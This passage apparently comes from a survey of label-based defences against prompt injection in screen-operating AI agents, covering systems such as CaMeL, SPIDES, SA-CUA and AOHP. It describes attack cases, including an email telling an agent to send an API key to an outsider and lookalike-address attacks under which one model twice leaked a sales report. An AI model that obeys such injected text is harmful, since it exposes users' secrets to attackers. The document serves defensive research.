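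In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) reran CaMeL on the same 97 tasks, without attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Their results imply that CaMeL completed 49 tasks and blocked 26. In the other 22, it allowed a plan that didn't do what the user wanted. A direct comparison with Fides is unreliable because the tests used different models.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that completion rates understate the value of label checks. Real products often ask the user to approve any consequential action, so an unprotected agent that completes 84% of tasks may need many approvals to do so. The researchers counted how many tasks each agent could finish without any approvals. With the model o3-mini, a basic agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3%, while Fides finished 50.1%. Their own system, Prudentia, finished 59.1%. It tells the planner about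 the labels and rules so that it can take them into account. Reducing the number of approvals is probably the best argument for labels, because people quickly stop reading approval prompts.

### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each action just before the agent takes it, so a long task may fail at its last step. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan first. It turns the plan into a map of every path the agent could take and tests rules against all of them. One rule, in the notation of temporal logic, is

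AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted),

which means that on every path, at every step, the agent may send a direct message only to a trusted recipient. If a plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT gives the planner an example of the failure and asks for a new plan.

CaMeLoT could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 action policies in advance. The other six depend on facts known only when the plan runs, such as who currently has access to a shared file. In the rerun, excluding the 22 failed plans, the two systems agreed on whether to allow or block a plan in 59 of 75 cases.

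CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. In a test scenario set in a security team's office, it caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers expected this because they had chosen rules that CaMeL's policies can't easily express.

Checking plans in advance would probably help less when an assistant operates a screen. CaMeLoT treats a value as untrusted if it can't establish the value's source before the plan runs, and most values in a plan for operating a screen are read from the screen as the plan runs. CaMeLoT might therefore reject many harmless plans.

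### One screen with three windows

Suppose a user's screen shows three windows:

- An email from an outsider. The outsider wrote it, and anyone may read it.
- A terminal displaying an API key. Only the user's own programs wrote the text, and only the user may read it.
- A document the user wrote, which the user and the user's team may read.

A recorder that gives a whole screenshot one label has to combine all three. The outsider could have written part of the image, so the image is untrusted. Only the user may read all of it, so it is also secret. An agent that has read the screenshot fails the trusted-action check, so it can't change anything, and it can send information only to the user.

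If the software labels each window separately, the planner receives the document, with variables in place of the email and the terminal text. In the table, the trusted-action check applies to changes and the either-check rule applies to messages.

| Action | One label for the screenshot | A label for each window |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the screen for the user | Allowed | Allowed |
| Rename the document, as the user asked | Blocked | Allowed |
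| Send the document to the team, as the user asked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Quote the outsider's email to the team, as the user asked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Send the key to the outsider, as the email asks | Blocked | Blocked |

Separate labels allow the useful actions again but still block the theft. To follow the email's instructions, the planner would have to open the email, which would make the planner's label untrusted. The planner could then send the key only to someone with permission to read the key, which the outsider doesn't have.

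The order of steps matters because a planner's label only gets stricter. If the user asks the agent to reply to the outsider and rename the document, it should rename the document first. Once it has opened the email, it needs the user's approval to rename anything.

A summary can still mislead the user in either case, because neither system treats an answer to the user as a consequential action.

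### Labels from windows and web pages

The simplest kind of label identifies which app each part of the screen belongs to. The window manager, the part of the operating system that arranges windows, has this information. These labels can distinguish the terminal from the document, but like a list of apps, they can't distinguish a colleague's email from a stranger's.

A browser has a finer record because it tracks each frame's origin, roughly the website that supplied it. This separates an advert from the news article around it. But *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single origin can serve a shop's own buttons, strangers' reviews and the user's private account details. If the browser trusts the whole origin, a review can trigger a purchase, but if it distrusts the origin, the user has to approve every click.

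SPIDES solves this by having websites label their own content. The site's operator adds two attributes to the page's code, one for whether the operator vouches for an element and one for who may read it. The user keeps a list of sites whose labels they trust, and SPIDES treats everything from other sites as untrusted.

The researchers built 28 linked websites with these labels and ran 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker chooses the model's output whenever the model has read hostile text. No attacks succeeded against SPIDES, while 53% to 73% succeeded against a defence based only on origins, depending on the model. Between 5% and 7% succeeded against Nikolić and colleagues' masking design, which lets the planner see short answers about hidden content.

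SPIDES completed 67% to 86% of the tasks, but it needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. The test also assumed a user who never approved anything unsafe. The larger obstacle is that websites would have to adopt the attributes and keep them accurate. Zverev and colleagues compare this to the accessibility information that many sites already provide, though many do so poorly.

SPIDES identifies readers by website, so it can't always distinguish a private message from a public comment on the same site. An injection could exploit this to move private text into public view without crossing a boundary that SPIDES checks.

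Separate labels also help with clicks. Foerster and colleagues doubted that such policies could work on screens because a click has no fixed meaning. SPIDES treats any click on a trusted site as potentially consequential. Seip and colleagues label the part of the screen under the pointer and block clicks in untrusted areas.

### Labels from the accessibility tree

The accessibility tree covers both web pages and desktop apps, and shows more structure than a window's outline does. Seip and colleagues use it to label a whole desktop. Their system, SA-CUA, hides everything except what its rules identify as coming from the app or website itself. They define untrusted content by who can change what appears, not by who typed it, so a comment count is untrusted because any stranger can raise it by adding a comment.

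The rules let no free text from outsiders through, but they also hide most trusted content. Across 160 captures from 18 web domains and 13 desktop apps, rules written by GPT-5.6 Luna hid 62% of trusted items, and rules written by the smaller Qwen3.8-27B hid 77%. On 36 ordinary computer tasks, SA-CUA completed 31% to 39%, compared with 58% for an unprotected agent. On successful tasks, SA-CUA used about 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times with caching.

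A web page can leave an element out of the tree or attach it to a different parent, so a rule that marks one container as trusted may also cover text from elsewhere. Seip and colleagues handle missing elements by hiding any part of the picture that has no entry in the tree. This is safe, but it also hides useful content.

### Where the labels break

A shared document is the clearest example of a page with several authors. Three people may have edited one paragraph, and the accessibility tree may present it as a single block. The document's editing history might show who wrote what, but a screen recorder would need access to it. Without that access, the whole paragraph has to carry the label of its least trusted author.

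Untrusted text also spreads within an app. Choudhary and colleagues needed 24 entries in their hand-written rules for a shopping site, partly because a seller's product description reappears in the cart, the order and the confirmation message. A rule that covers only the product page would miss those copies.

Pasting can remove the label. If the user copies a paragraph from the outsider's email into their own document, a system that labels text by window would treat it as the user's writing. To prevent this, the clipboard would have to carry the label along with the text, and the document would have to store it. A system that doesn't track pasting could distrust any document that has ever received pasted text, but that would include most documents.

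Pictures of text cause a similar problem. If the user drops a screenshot of the email into the document, the accessibility tree may contain only an image, but a model can read every word. The image needs its own label, which has to stay attached when someone crops or saves the image.

Model summaries are probably the worst case for a recorder, because under the combination rule a single untrusted input makes the whole summary untrusted. Suppose a recorder takes a screenshot every ten seconds, and one in 20 contains a stranger's text. A ten-minute summary covers 60 screenshots. If they were independent, the chance that none contained a stranger's text would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. In practice, screenshots with strangers' text come in runs, so more summaries would be clean, but most of a day's summaries could still be untrusted.

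The recorder could instead write a separate summary for each source, keeping the user's own writing apart from web pages and incoming messages. This would preserve the labels but lose some of the connections that make a summary useful, such as that the user changed a document because of an email. Costa and colleagues mention research that tries to identify which inputs influenced a model's answer and drops the labels of the rest. That would make labels less restrictive, but it would depend on the analysis being right.

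### Taint tracking in the operating system

An operating system is well placed to keep labels attached as data moves between apps. *AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) builds on TaintDroid to add taint tracking to a modified version of Android. When an agent opens a payment app, AOHP keeps the card number in a protected store and shows the agent a placeholder that reveals only the type of data. To pay, the agent passes the placeholder to a trusted part of the system, which checks the policy, asks the user if necessary, and fills in the real number.

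The label stays with the number when it is copied or reformatted, and AOHP checks the label before anything displays, saves or sends the data. App developers can mark sensitive fields, and AOHP uses detection rules for fields they haven't marked.

The evidence for AOHP's security is limited. The researchers ran five checks on one payment app, which they had built and labelled for the purpose, and AOHP passed all five. They tested, for example, whether AOHP hid account details from the agent and asked for consent before a transfer, but they didn't test it against a planted hostile instruction.

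The researchers also gave an agent 30 phone tasks, with partial credit for unfinished ones. It averaged 75.56% on AOHP, fully solving 20 tasks, and 54.44% on ordinary Android, fully solving 13. These results measure how much easier AOHP makes apps to operate, but not whether its security works.

AOHP's labels are mainly for keeping information secret. In the three-window example, they could keep the key from the agent, but they wouldn't mark the outsider's email as something the agent shouldn't obey.

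### What shipped recorders label

No released screen recorder appears to label content by author. Public descriptions of Recall, Chronicle and Computer History cover controls for apps and websites, but not labels for who wrote a passage. A company could keep such labels without advertising them, though it would have little reason to hide a security feature.

A label showing where content came from needs a separate field that neither the model nor the page can alter, like the one Codex uses for message authors. The attributions in Computer History's sample summary are not labels of this kind, because a model wrote them as ordinary prose and could get them wrong or leave them out.

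"Provenance" can also mean how software found an item on the screen. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) describes a tool that labels each item as coming from the accessibility tree, character recognition or the image. These labels help a developer find out why a click missed, but they don't show whether a sentence came from the user or a stranger.

### Origin and authority

Even a perfectly accurate label of who wrote an instruction doesn't establish whether the assistant should follow it. That also depends on authority, which is permission for a particular person to have the assistant take a particular action.

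Suppose the user has written "delete the old project files" in a notes app, and now asks the assistant to summarise the notes. The user wrote the note, so it is trusted, and deleting the files would pass the trusted-action check. But the user hasn't asked the assistant to act on the note. They may have meant to make a backup first, or may have written it a year ago and changed their mind.

A good planner would probably notice that deleting files isn't part of summarising notes, but if it didn't, the labels wouldn't prevent the deletion. Kolluri and colleagues accept this limit, and say label checks can replace human approval as a defence against attackers but not against a model's misunderstandings. The danger is greater for an assistant like Coco, which looks for tasks on the screen and could easily mistake a reminder for one.

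Suppose the user's manager sends a message asking for a payment to a supplier. Treating the message as untrusted would block a routine part of the user's job, but if the assistant trusts everything from the manager, those messages can also make it delete files or forward private email. The manager may be entitled to request payments but not these other actions, and a large payment may need a second person's approval.

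The assistant also has to identify the origin correctly, which attackers make harder by imitating people with authority. Seip and colleagues ran ten difficult attacks against two Claude models in their default settings. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten. Two succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, which each time sent a sales report to someone whose email address resembled a colleague's. Checking the address against the user's contacts would have caught both attacks, but it wouldn't catch an attacker who had broken into the colleague's real account.

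A user can give text authority by endorsing it. Kolluri and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to complete a ten-item to-do list from an email. Instead of approving ten separate actions, the user can endorse the list once, and Prudentia relabels it as trusted. This saves effort, but the user still has to read all ten items, and the new label doesn't limit what the agent may do with them.

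Seip and colleagues endorse individual values instead. If a user asks for a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends one, SA-CUA uses trusted sources to work out which package to expect, without seeing the post's answer. It then accepts the post's answer only if the two match. For the manager's request, a similar check could confirm the supplier's account number against the company's records, but it couldn't confirm that the company owes the money.

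A workable system would probably store permissions separately from labels. For example, the user might allow the assistant to pay a named supplier up to £500 a month when the manager asks. The software would use the label to check that the manager sent the request, take the account number from the company's records, and compare the amount with the limit. If the manager asked the assistant to delete a folder, no permission would cover the request, so the assistant would have to ask the user.
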